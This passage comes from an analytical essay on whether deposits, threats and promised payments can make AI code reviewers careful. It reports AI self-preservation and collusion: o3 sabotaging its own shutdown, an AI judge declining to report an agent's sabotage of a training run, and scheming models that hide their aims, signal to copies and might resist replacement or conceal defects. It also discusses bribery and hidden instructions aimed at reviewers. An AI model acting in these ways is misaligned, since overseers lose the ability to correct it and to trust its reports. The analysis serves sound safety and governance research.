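The deposit can also discourage the operator from taking bribes. An attacker who wants to buy an approval is more likely to bribe the operator than the model, because the operator is more likely to have a use for the money. Attackers can also try to influence the model directly by hiding instructions in the code under review. The deposit gives the operator a reason to defend against such instructions, but it doesn't make the model better at resisting them.

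An operator could run the same model twice on the same change, with identical instructions and tools, staking $1,000 on the first review and nothing on the second. The model would receive the same input both times, so the deposit couldn't affect whether the model opens another file, checks the units or stops after a skim. A human doing the first review would know about the $1,000 and might read more slowly because of it.

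The operator could mention the deposit in the prompt, and the model might then behave differently. But unless the model had some way to check that the deposit existed, the same sentence would have the same effect if the operator had staked nothing.

Employees rarely own the money their company stands to lose, but they still take care because the company passes some of the pressure on to them through praise, bonuses, promotion and the threat of dismissal. An operator can pass pressure on by retraining or replacing the model, but this changes the reviewer that handles later cases. To affect how carefully the current model reviews the current change, the operator would need a promise or threat that the model responds to.

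Even an agent that pays for its own computation, and would have to stop working once its deposits were gone, can go bankrupt without ever having tried to avoid it. Slashing would then remove careless agents from the market, much as it removed the malicious auditors in Shen and colleagues' simulation. As with reputation scores, customers would benefit from the selection alone.

The deposit should therefore come from whoever can improve the review. If the customer of a service like Copilot's pays it, the vendor has no direct reason to train a better reviewer. If the vendor pays it, the customer may still choose the cheapest tier.

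## Whether models respond to promised rewards and penalties

An operator with money at stake can try to pass some of the pressure on to its reviewer by writing a promise or threat into the prompt. Many people believe this works. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models "tend to do better if you threaten them". Researchers have tested whether promises and threats change four things that matter in a reviewer: ability, effort, honesty about doubt, and strategy towards others.

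### Ability

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton business school, tested eight promises, threats and appeals on five models. These included offers of a $1,000 tip and a trillion-dollar tip, and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. The models answered each of 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times with every prompt.

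On average, the prompts made no meaningful difference. Only 15 of 80 comparisons with a plain prompt were statistically significant, and some of those showed worse performance. The largest gain, almost 10 percentage points on the engineering questions, came from giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. The prompt closest to a reviewer's stake was an email threatening to shut the model down unless it got the question right 100 times out of 100. Two Gemini models did worse with this prompt because they discussed the email instead of answering the question.

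Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points and fell by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that prompts have large, unpredictable effects on individual questions, but chance could account for many of these changes. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by at least 36 points about 1.5% of the time, and the study allowed almost 12,000 such comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested.

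*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving a small sudoku. The prompts varied in whether they offered pay and whether they told the model to act as a human participant.

| Prompt | No pay | $0.50 per correct answer |
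|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% correct | 68.6% correct |
| Acting as a human participant | 68.6% correct | 68.6% correct |

A neutral prompt that mentioned neither pay nor people scored 68.5%. Each figure averages 3,680 answers, so the offer of pay is unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about 3 points. The models had room to improve, since they solved only 25% of the sudokus. But the researchers limited each reply to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), including any reasoning, and set reasoning effort to high for every prompt where it was adjustable. If the offer of pay had led a model to reason for longer, it would soon have reached the token limit.

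### Effort

Writing tasks give a model more freedom to do a better or worse job. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another. Each model chose consistently enough for the researchers to rank the outcomes and predict about 94% of its other choices.

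The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They were promised that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. AI judges who did not see the promise compared the entry written for a high-ranked outcome with the one written for a low-ranked outcome, and entries from other pairs of prompts were compared in the same way.

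| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons the first won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranked high | Winning funds an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | Mentions no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no different from chance. The models did better work when urged, so they were capable of it, but promising them an outcome they preferred didn't lead them to do it. Urging also made the essays, abstracts and reports longer, and the judges tended to favour longer texts, so the 76.8% may exaggerate the improvement. The translations did become more fluent, though.

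The preferred outcomes were causes such as saving lives, and nothing good or bad would happen to the model itself. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a personal stake, with prompts that promised the model $1,000 or threatened it with a loss or punishment. When a task carried a reward or punishment, the five models, all older ones, reported more motivation and chose it more often. The effect on their work varied by model.

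In four of the five models, the threat of losing money improved the work more than the promise of gaining it. This is the most encouraging result for deposits, which also threaten a loss. The threat consistently made answers longer too, but a longer review isn't necessarily a more careful one. Discouragement had a more reliable effect, since all five models did worse work after reading that the task was meaningless.

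### Honesty

An honest reviewer should admit doubt when the penalty for a wrong approval is much larger than the reward for a right one. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using questions they could decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points, and declining earned nothing. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), or about 99% when *λ* is 100. But the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0 to 100, even on a set of extremely hard questions where most of their answers were wrong.

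The models could have avoided most of the loss by acting on their stated confidence. On the hardest questions with high penalties, GPT-5-mini scored −0.54 on a scale where declining everything scores 0 and getting everything wrong scores about −1. When the researchers applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence themselves, the score rose to −0.09. Instructing the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

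The wording of the options can matter far more than the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. A team that saw only the 91% might mistakenly think the stakes had made its reviewer cautious.

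Larger models may do better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more questions as the required confidence rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. This is another reason to have the team set the threshold and ask the reviewer only for a probability.

### Strategy

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting (cheating the other), but both do better if both cooperate. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three models play ten rounds with the payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more when the stakes were low, while Mistral Large defected more when they were high. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed only a weak and inconsistent pattern, and in Vietnamese at the lowest stakes it seemed to misread the numbers and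 seek penalties.

Multiplying every payoff by ten is a poor test of whether models care about payoffs, because the best move stays the same and even a perfectly selfish player has no reason to react. For a reviewer, however, a larger penalty makes careful checking more worthwhile if the effort it takes stays the same.

Huynh and colleagues varied the incentive itself in a second game. Three players could each contribute 10 points to a pot, which the game multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and shared equally. Players always lost points by contributing, but only a third of a point at the highest multiplier. The models generally contributed more often as the multiplier rose. When prompted to be selfish, however, they contributed at most 2% of the time. Instructions also had more effect than reputation in Erlei and Meub's markets.

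A penalty can change a model's choice even when it is only described in the prompt. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) reports that some models gave up points in a game to avoid an option that the prompt described as painful enough.

Together, these studies suggest that promises and threats affect what a model chooses more readily than how well it works. A threatened penalty might therefore make a reviewer choose to reject more changes without making it better at finding faults in them.

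### Crime and punishment in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) imposed penalties on models in a simulation, rather than only promising them. The simulation, CoordX World, is a town where ten agents running xAI's Grok can work, talk, vote, steal, punch or intimidate one another, and set fire to buildings. Each agent has its own character and takes one turn per simulated hour. The researchers preregistered four studies and carried out 79 main runs.

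Study 1 tested prevention. In the strictest version, the system checked every action and blocked any crime before it took effect. It blocked 87 attempts over three runs, and no crime occurred, although one town collapsed when agents ran out of energy. Keeping a permanent, signed record of every action, without enforcement, made little difference to crime.

Study 2 compared prevention with punishment. Agents could report a crime at the police station, and the offender was penalised if the report was proven. In one version the chance of proof matched clearance rates for real crimes in Australia, and in another the signed record proved every genuine report. Over five runs of each condition, the agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with uncertain proof, 260 with certain proof and none with prevention. This was a weak test of punishment, because victims went to the police station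 to report only 16% of crimes when proof was uncertain and 4% when it was certain.

Study 3 let agents report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% in the other version, and there were 118 crimes in total, compared with 154. Yet penalized agents kept committing crimes as before. They offended again after 49 of the 57 penalties, and seven of the other eight penalties came so close to the end of a run that the agent had little chance to reoffend. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn.

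Study 4 divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. When this host was dishonest, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and punished innocent agents 55 times. When the other organisations checked every action themselves, the same cheating achieved nothing. The victims of the dishonest host didn't retaliate, and they kept complaining even though none of the 42 complaints succeeded.

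The preventive rules held in every run and would hold for any model, whatever its goals. GitHub's limits on which files Copilot may approve work the same way, since a reviewer that cannot approve changes to payment code needs no incentive to avoid approving them.

The evidence on punishment is much weaker. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 penalties in Study 3 and committed 86% of the crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. The penalties were therefore working against its instructions, so its persistence may not show that models generally ignore penalties.

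Offenders also still gained more than they lost on average. By the researchers' rough estimate, an act of intimidation, the most common crime, gained the offender 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the average loss was about 69 points per crime even when proof was certain. An agent that cared only about points should have kept offending unless victims reported at least 38% of crimes.

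The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it wasn't, which may indicate deterrence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. But every agent in CoordX World used the same Grok model, and each condition had only three to five runs. The researchers also designed the technology they were testing, though they published their code and reported every run.

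### Three explanations for a null result

A promised reward may fail to improve a model's work because the model is already trying as hard as it can. Belotti and colleagues favour this explanation, arguing that models have "no effort margin to adjust" because their design fixes how much computation each query triggers. Their argument doesn't fit models that can reason longer before they answer, a reviewer that can open one more file, or the writing experiment, where urging the models produced better work. It may still explain some results on short questions.

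The model may instead disbelieve the promise. Nobody paid these models, and a model has good reason to doubt a stranger who offers it a trillion dollars. A sentence in a prompt may not be enough to convince it. Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead, and o3's beliefs about its grader then strongly affected whether it kept its promises. But disbelief doesn't stop every stated consequence from having an effect. Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote worse when told that their success would fund something harmful, although that sponsor was also imaginary.

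The third possibility is that the model understands and believes the promise but doesn't care about what it offers. A model has little obvious use for money. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models didn't write better even when promised outcomes they consistently chose, which fits this explanation best. Other incentives could still motivate them, since o3 did respond to what it believed would earn a training reward.

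In the honesty tests, some models may also be unable to follow the rule. Moon gave small models both the chance that an answer was right and the confidence the rule required, but they barely took the requirement into account. This result looks more like a failure to apply a simple rule than indifference to the score.

### An experiment for a reviewer

A team could tell the three explanations apart by giving a reviewer a mix of sound changes and changes with planted faults, under four prompts. The first would say nothing about stakes, the second would ask for a thorough review, and the third would state a penalty for each wrong verdict. The fourth would state the same penalty and let the reviewer check that it was real, for example by looking up an account from which the company had deducted earlier penalties. The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with the first prompt.

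| Prompt | Already trying | Disbelieves the promise | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a thorough review | No improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| States a penalty | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| States a penalty the reviewer can check | No improvement | Improvement | No improvement |

The reviewer counts as improved only if it catches more faults without blocking more sound changes. The team should also record how many files it opens and how much computation it uses, because these measure effort more directly than the verdict does.

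If the penalty did help, the team would need one more prompt to find out why, because a model might treat any mention of money as a hint that the task is important. This prompt would describe a penalty of the same size, imposed at random regardless of the verdict. By the diligence condition, such a penalty gives the reviewer no reason to take care. If the reviewer improved just as much, it would be responding to the mention of money rather than to the stake.

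The experiment would need about 1,500 faulty changes per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of faults caught. At the price of GitHub's cheapest reviews, reviewing them would cost less than $300 per prompt, and reviewing an equal number of sound changes would add about the same amount.

None of the studies above ran this experiment. Zhou and Ackerman's design was the closest, but their models wrote texts instead of reviewing them, had nothing of their own to lose, and couldn't check whether the promise was real.

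*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers, but the promised consequences fell on the model under review. Three open models judged whether other models' answers were safe. Some prompts added that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model under review, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. All three judges became slightly more lenient on average under each of these prompts. The paper's summary gives the average fall in "unsafe" verdicts as 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but its full results for the two safety datasets average about 1.6. The largest fall on those datasets, from 33.1% to 23.3%, was for borderline answers under the prompt about release to millions of users, which ought to have made the judge stricter.

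In one dataset, the judges also called fewer clearly safe answers unsafe, so they had become less cautious overall and showed no sign of better judgement. One of them wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgements found no mention of the consequences. A code reviewer that knows the author badly needs approval by Friday might become more lenient in the same way, and its explanation might not mention that need.

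## The objection that a model has no lasting interests

Promises and threats may do little for a model's work because the model has nothing to gain or lose. This objection combines three claims that need separate tests. A penalty gives a reviewer a stake only if all of the following hold:

1. Persistence: the reviewer still exists when the penalty falls.
2. Concern: the penalty harms something the reviewer cares about.
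3. Expectation: the reviewer expects the penalty while it is deciding how carefully to read.

According to the objection, models meet none of these conditions. Suppose a model approves a change in March, and in November somebody finds a security hole in it. The model's session ended within minutes of the approval, and a fine would take away money that the model never wanted. When it approved the change, the model had no reason to think about problems that might appear months later.

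### Predicting a consequence and bearing it

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that a bad decision can damage a human operator's future, whereas the consequences of an AI system's bad decision fall on the people and organisations responsible for it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can make the simulation finish by accepting less accurate results or by switching off the diagnostic that reveals the problem. Either action completes the task but hides evidence that the scientists need. A scientist who did this knowingly would know beforehand that they were risking their career. The laboratory can retrain the agent, restrict its tools or shut it down, but DeBardeleben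 regards these measures as engineering. An update matters for its effect on the product, whereas a sanction matters to a person because it changes their future.

DeBardeleben agrees that a capable agent can foresee consequences and couldn't plan otherwise. But an agent can predict that a shortcut will hide a problem and still take the shortcut, if its deployment rewards finished tasks strongly enough. DeBardeleben writes that prediction "does not give the system a personal future to protect". Better foresight may even help the agent find shortcuts whose harms appear later.

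The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle whether a model can have a reason to take care. A penalty comes after the decision, so it can influence the decision only if the reviewer expects it. An engineer who will certainly be punished for a faulty bridge, but doesn't know it, has no extra reason to check the bridge. The reviewer has a reason to take care if it expects, when it decides, that a mistake would harm something it cares about. That thing has to last until the harm occurs, but it doesn't have to be the reviewer. An engineer who is about to die can still check a bridge carefully for the sake of the people who will cross it.

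### What is left in November

A penalty also has to fall on the right agent or agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty keeps misbehaving, and only punishing both would deter them. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law has to draw the boundaries between AI agents according to their goals.

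With an AI reviewer, it isn't obvious what to punish. An instance, meaning one running session of the model, reads the change and gives the verdict. After the session ends, only its logs remain, so a penalty could affect the instance only during the session, for example by cutting off its tools after a failed spot check. There may also be many instances to choose from. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and consults models from several other companies. When the FBI arrives three months later to ask about illegal network access, some of the AIs involved no longer exist.

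The weights last much longer, since a company can store them indefinitely. It can also delete, retire or retrain them. But one set of weights may handle a huge number of reviews, as with OpenAI's reviewer. No company would retire such a model over one bad approval, so an instance could reasonably conclude that its own verdict would not affect the weights' future.

There is a little evidence on whether an instance would mind losing its copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interest to their copies, but the models may simply have reacted to a more dramatic prompt.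 Wording did affect o3, which resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself".

An agent with its own memory and account is a more promising target for penalties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on such agents because they keep a record of past dealings and adapt to them. The agent's memory can still contain the March approval in November, and a penalty can reduce its money, permissions or access to computation. DeBardeleben points out that the surrounding infrastructure usually provides this continuity. But companies respond to fines even though their continuity depends on files and contracts.

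A more serious problem is that by November the operator may have replaced the model with a newer one that uses the same memory and account. The new model can read about the mistake and be more careful from then on. But the old model had a reason to be careful in March only if it cared what would happen to the agent after it was replaced.

A character can outlast a session too, if training and instructions lead the model to play it every time. Leibo and colleagues mention people who say they are in romantic relationships with chatbot personas they have built up over long conversations. Such a persona depends on both the chat record and the particular model, so retiring the model can feel like the death of a loved one. A code reviewer might play a stern senior engineer. The company could rewrite or retire that character, but this would deter careless approvals only if the model cared about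 the character's future. The character could help more directly, since a model playing an engineer who takes pride in catching unit errors may look for them even if nobody would punish a miss.

### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose to create a lasting target by law. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AIs run. It would work as follows:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp and discloses the ownership. The A-corp can then hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued.
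2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Any action signed with the key counts as the A-corp's own.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other AIs. One may only read settings, for example, while another may spend up to $100.
4. Anyone who deals with the A-corp checks its signature against a public registry.

This would solve what Arbel and colleagues call the thin identity problem, which is to connect an AI's action to a responsible person. The thick identity problem is to sort AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can influence the AIs themselves. To solve the thick problem, they rely on their resource constraint thesis, which holds that an AI needs money and computation whatever its goal. A court that takes the A-corp's money therefore makes the goal harder to reach.

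An A-corp that sells code reviews might have $60,000 and spend $10,000 a month on computation. If a court orders it to pay $50,000 for a careless approval, it can run for only one more month. That would be a serious setback for an AI manager with any long-term goal, whether catching faults or making paperclips. The manager therefore has a reason to pay for more thorough reviews of risky changes. It also has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the money or break the law. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to make mistakes, but argue that badly organised A-corps will go bankrupt and coherent ones will stay in business.

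The argument works better for the manager than for the instance that reads the change. If the instance's only goal is to finish this review, and the A-corp has already paid for the computation, the A-corp's bankruptcy next month would not interfere with that goal. Arbel and colleagues suggest rewarding subordinate AIs by letting them use some of the A-corp's resources for their own purposes, but this assumes they have purposes that outlast the task.

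Bankruptcy also removes careless reviewers slowly when disasters are rare. Suppose a careless A-corp approves 1,000 changes a month. It would last ten months on average if one approval in 10,000 led to a ruinous claim, and about 83 years if one in a million did.

The money may also disappear before anyone can claim it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could withdraw all the assets and close the A-corp, although they expect the owner of a successful one to keep it going. They would give owners limited liability by default, so an owner would usually risk only what is invested in the A-corp. They also argue that the law should eventually require AIs to act in public only through A-corps.

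### Agents that can change their names

Leibo and colleagues want to decide what legal status an AI needs without first deciding what it is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can assign separately. Maritime law, for example, lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. This works without anyone believing that the ship cares what happens to it. A court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or withdraw its permission to operate.

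The ship is a good model for compensation but a poor one for deterrence, because the threat of arrest influences only the owner. Leibo and colleagues say sanctions can deter, satisfy people's wish for justice, take a faulty AI out of service, or correct its behaviour. Only deterrence requires the AI to expect the penalty and care about it. So a team can remove or correct a bad reviewer even if the objection is entirely right.

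Deterrence also fails if the agent can escape its record. Leibo and colleagues argue that AIs lack identity friction, the difficulty people have in changing their bodies and relationships. An agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, which would make switching identities especially easy (the problem of "cheap pseudonyms"). They compare this to a phoenix company, which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name.

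They describe two ways to restore the friction. In an individualist system, each agent has a permanent identifier that nobody can sell, perhaps with money attached. An agent that causes harm loses its registration and its money, while similar agents keep operating. In a relational system, an agent can operate only as part of a network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations. After a failure, its supervisors may lose some of their powers, its colleagues may go on probation, and later agents from the same line face closer checks.

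The relational system suits AI reviewers particularly well. Copies of a model share its blind spots, so checking the whole line is more useful than cancelling one registration. But collective punishment is a weaker deterrent, because a careful reviewer may suffer for another's mistake.

### Deterrence without feeling

Even a permanent identity doesn't guarantee that the agent minds a penalty. Arbel and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to mind emotionally. They use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. In this sense, a system has a goal if it acts in varied ways that tend to bring about the same result, and tries another route when the first is blocked. *E. coli* bacteria change course as the nutrients and toxins around them change, and we can describe this as goal-seeking without knowing whether they feel anything. By the same reasoning, a penalty will influence a competent goal-seeking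 AI if it makes the AI's goal harder to reach and the AI learns of it in time.

This reply avoids having to settle whether models are conscious, but it doesn't show that any particular penalty will work. The penalty has to obstruct a goal the reviewer is pursuing while it reads the change, and an observer can easily misjudge that goal. Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't write better to obtain outcomes they preferred, and agents in the CoordX World simulation mostly kept offending after a penalty. However, o3 responded to what it believed its grader would reward. Some goals therefore influence behaviour, but so far there is little sign that money, or a good record for its own sake, is one of them.

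### A reviewer that cares about the project

A stake doesn't have to be selfish. A reviewer could want the project to do well without caring about its own money, reputation or survival. If it approved a security hole, the hole would harm something it cares about, even if the reviewer no longer existed when the harm occurred.

A reviewer that cares about the project would avoid one of the main problems with penalties, which have to grow when the company traces fewer faults to whoever approved them, because it counts the fault itself as the loss. Suppose a careful read costs $40 and lowers the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 1%. If the reviewer gives a fault the same weight as losing $1,000, it has enough reason to read carefully even if the company never traces any faults.

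The reviewer's goal has to be indexical, though. Arbel and colleagues use this term for goals that count only if the agent itself achieves them, as distinct from goals that anyone can fulfil. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend does it. A reviewer that just wants faults caught will welcome a better reviewer, but one that wants to catch them itself may resist being replaced, even though it cares nothing for money.

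DeBardeleben would use the word "alignment" for a reviewer's concern for the project, and alignment of this kind resembles a person's moral upbringing. Societies don't rely on upbringing alone, and a company can't easily rely on a reviewer's good intentions either. The company can't strengthen those intentions by changing a number in a contract, and it has to infer them from behaviour. On routine work, a reviewer that is careful except when it has a reason to let a fault through would look just as devoted as one that cares about the project.

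Unselfish concern can also lead to a bad approval. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action never be the only one to review it, and that the reviewer have a different task or independent information. A second reviewer with the same values as the first might excuse the same things.

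### What a selfish reviewer might do

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) explains that the usual ways to influence human agents, from performance pay to fines, depend on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers might instead try to build a model that does care about its own future, but this could backfire. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that an AI built to care about its own resources would bring back "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve".

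One such conflict would arise if someone opened a pull request to replace the company's reviewer with a newer model. A reviewer that values its future fees would have a reason to find something wrong with this change, while one without self-interest could judge it like any other. Kolt and DeBardeleben both warn that a model with an interest in continuing to operate might resist shutdown, which would weaken one of the main ways to stop an AI that is causing harm.

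DeBardeleben also warns that a self-interested system might hide defects to keep its authority. Suppose the reviewer finds in June that it approved a security hole in March. Reporting the mistake would cost it $2,000. If it doesn't report the mistake, there is a 30% chance that someone else finds the hole and the reviewer pays $5,000. That is an average loss of $1,500, so the reviewer does better by not reporting. Charging only $1,400 for mistakes that the reviewer reports itself would solve this case. But to set that charge, the team would have to know the chance of discovery, which is lowest for the subtle holes the team most needs to hear about.

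Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. AI agents often cause harm because they can't do the job, rather than because they put their own interests first, as human agents do. A customer service agent may get a company's policy wrong because the situation is unfamiliar. In the diligence condition, this is the case where care barely lowers the chance of a bad approval, so no penalty can help. Kolt was writing about agents much weaker than today's. A modern reviewer can often choose between opening another file and stopping, so incentives can affect more of its behavior, but they still can't remove its blind spots.

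### Promises to an AI with its own aims

Some researchers favour rewards because they fear that training will produce AIs with unwanted aims anyway. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that hides its aims and sometimes sabotages its company's safety work. The AI has no more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, and it expects a more capable model to replace it soon. Since that model may not share its aims, the AI could gain more from a deal with people than from continued sabotage.

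The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its aims, stop the sabotage and report any security holes it knows of. It would also disclose the secret signals that let one copy approve another's bad work, which would matter a lot if both were reviewers. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

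According to Redwood Research, the main difficulty is making the promise believable. The AI can't go to court, and the company controls almost everything it sees. Researchers often tell models false things in tests, so a real offer may look like another trick. Even negotiating is risky for the AI, since the company may learn its secrets while the AI forgets the conversation. Redwood Research recommends paying promptly for small deals that people can check at once, to build a record of kept promises. It also suggests that companies reserve a marker in prompts for true statements.

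To apply this to a reviewer, a company would first have to tell the model about the deal in every session. It could put a summary in the prompt, but Redwood Research thinks that training the model on documents about the deal would probably work better. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs about its grader in a similar way. The persona that accepts the deal may also differ from the one that reviews code, in which case the promise would not bind the reviewer. The company would have to keep the weights and the full record of each review, perhaps for years.

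An honest reviewer might accept money to stop sabotage it was never committing. Redwood Research would therefore pay only AIs that really were scheming and could help. That gives any reviewer that values the payment a reason to confess falsely. The company could reduce this risk by paying only for confessions it can check, such as one that identifies a particular approval and the fault the reviewer deliberately let through.

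### Small payments to cautious AIs

An AI might still prefer a small chance of enormous power to any realistic payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, suggests training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them. The paper's ideal is the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how cautious it is. Utility never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes.

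Suppose an AI sees a 50% chance of successfully rebelling against human control and would be left with nothing if it failed. Rebellion then has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it for cooperating, it prefers to cooperate when the payment has a utility of about 0.98. With *α* = 0.01, that takes $394, or about 10 cents a day when spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year. If the AI puts the chance of payment at 90%, about $81 is enough.

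A daily wage is of little use to a reviewer that exists for ten minutes. If each instance cares only about itself, the company would have to promise each one a lump sum, to be spent later on something it values. At $81 each, 10,000 reviews a month would cost $810,000. If the instances care equally about one another, a single payment could cover them all. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every instance because nobody can be sure which of these is true, but its low prices are based on instances that work for much longer. The proposal therefore suits a lasting agent with an account better than a reviewer that starts fresh with every pull request.

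For such an agent, a small wage could outweigh a very large bribe. Suppose its future wages are worth $500 and it will certainly receive them unless the company catches it approving a known fault. With *α* = 0.01, they have a utility of 0.993. An attacker offers it a fortune for an approval, and the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the attacker will pay. If it can keep the bribe even when caught, accepting is worth at most

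0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *k*) × 0.993,

where *k* is the chance of being caught. The agent refuses if *k* is above about 3%, however large the fortune. A reviewer that valued every dollar equally needed a deposit of at least $12,700 to turn down a bribe of only $10,000. But if the attacker pays the fortune in advance, the cautious agent takes it, because its utility is close to 1. The company would also need a way to confiscate the money.

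Wages encourage careful reading only if they depend on it. For work that is hard to judge, the paper suggests paying later, when people can evaluate it better, or examining a random part of it in depth. It advises against paying in points that the company controls, because an AI might learn to care about the points and still have other aims that would make a risky rebellion attractive. The paper conjectures that, since almost any aim requires real resources, training an AI to be cautious about resources should limit those other aims too.

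Training a reviewer to be cautious could also change its character in unwanted ways. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that models trained on one narrow habit sometimes adopt a whole personality that fits it, and that cautious personalities include timid and easily satisfied ones. A timid reviewer might block sound changes, while an easily satisfied one might approve changes after only skimming them. The team would have to test for both problems by giving the reviewer a mix of sound changes and changes with planted faults.

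The paper accepts that it might be better for AIs not to want resources at all. But it argues that this may be very hard to achieve, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and many training tasks reward it for doing so. This argument applies more strongly to general-purpose agents than to a reviewer that only reads code and returns a verdict. If a company can train such a reviewer without any desire for money, it has little reason to instill that desire just so it can threaten to withhold pay.

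## The stake held by the people and firms behind the model

A company can also leave the model without a stake and hold somebody else answerable for relying on it. People already treat most equipment this way. If a lift falls, its owner has to show that somebody inspected it. For an AI reviewer, this arrangement improves later approvals only if whoever bears the loss can change how the model reviews and loses enough to have a reason to do so.

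### How a loss reaches the next approval

According to DeBardeleben, liability reaches a model only "indirectly through deployment choices". Suppose a model reviews 10,000 changes a month, 100 of which have a serious fault. It catches 60, and the 40 it misses do $5,000 of damage each, or $200,000 in all. A better model would catch 70 and cost an extra $2 per review. If the company bears all the damage, switching saves it $50,000 a month for an extra $20,000, so it should switch, whether or not the new model has any information about the money.

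But if 70% of the damage falls on customers who never get compensation, the better model saves the company only $15,000 and isn't worth buying. A law or contract that made the company compensate those customers would make the model worth buying.

The company can respond in other ways. If customers see a renamed product's old name, the team could write a test that renames a product and checks the page. That might take an afternoon, and it would stop this fault but few others. The team could instead raise the confidence the reviewer needs before it approves a change, which is just as quick and sends doubtful changes of every kind to people. It could also stop the model from approving changes to payment code. This keeps the model from making some of the most expensive mistakes, but people then have to read all the sound payment changes too. Replacing the model affects every approval and may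 bring new blind spots, so the team has to test the replacement first.

DeBardeleben stresses that a company has to take such steps before an accident. A lawsuit settles who pays, but it comes too late to stop the approval that caused the damage.

### Who can respond, and how quickly

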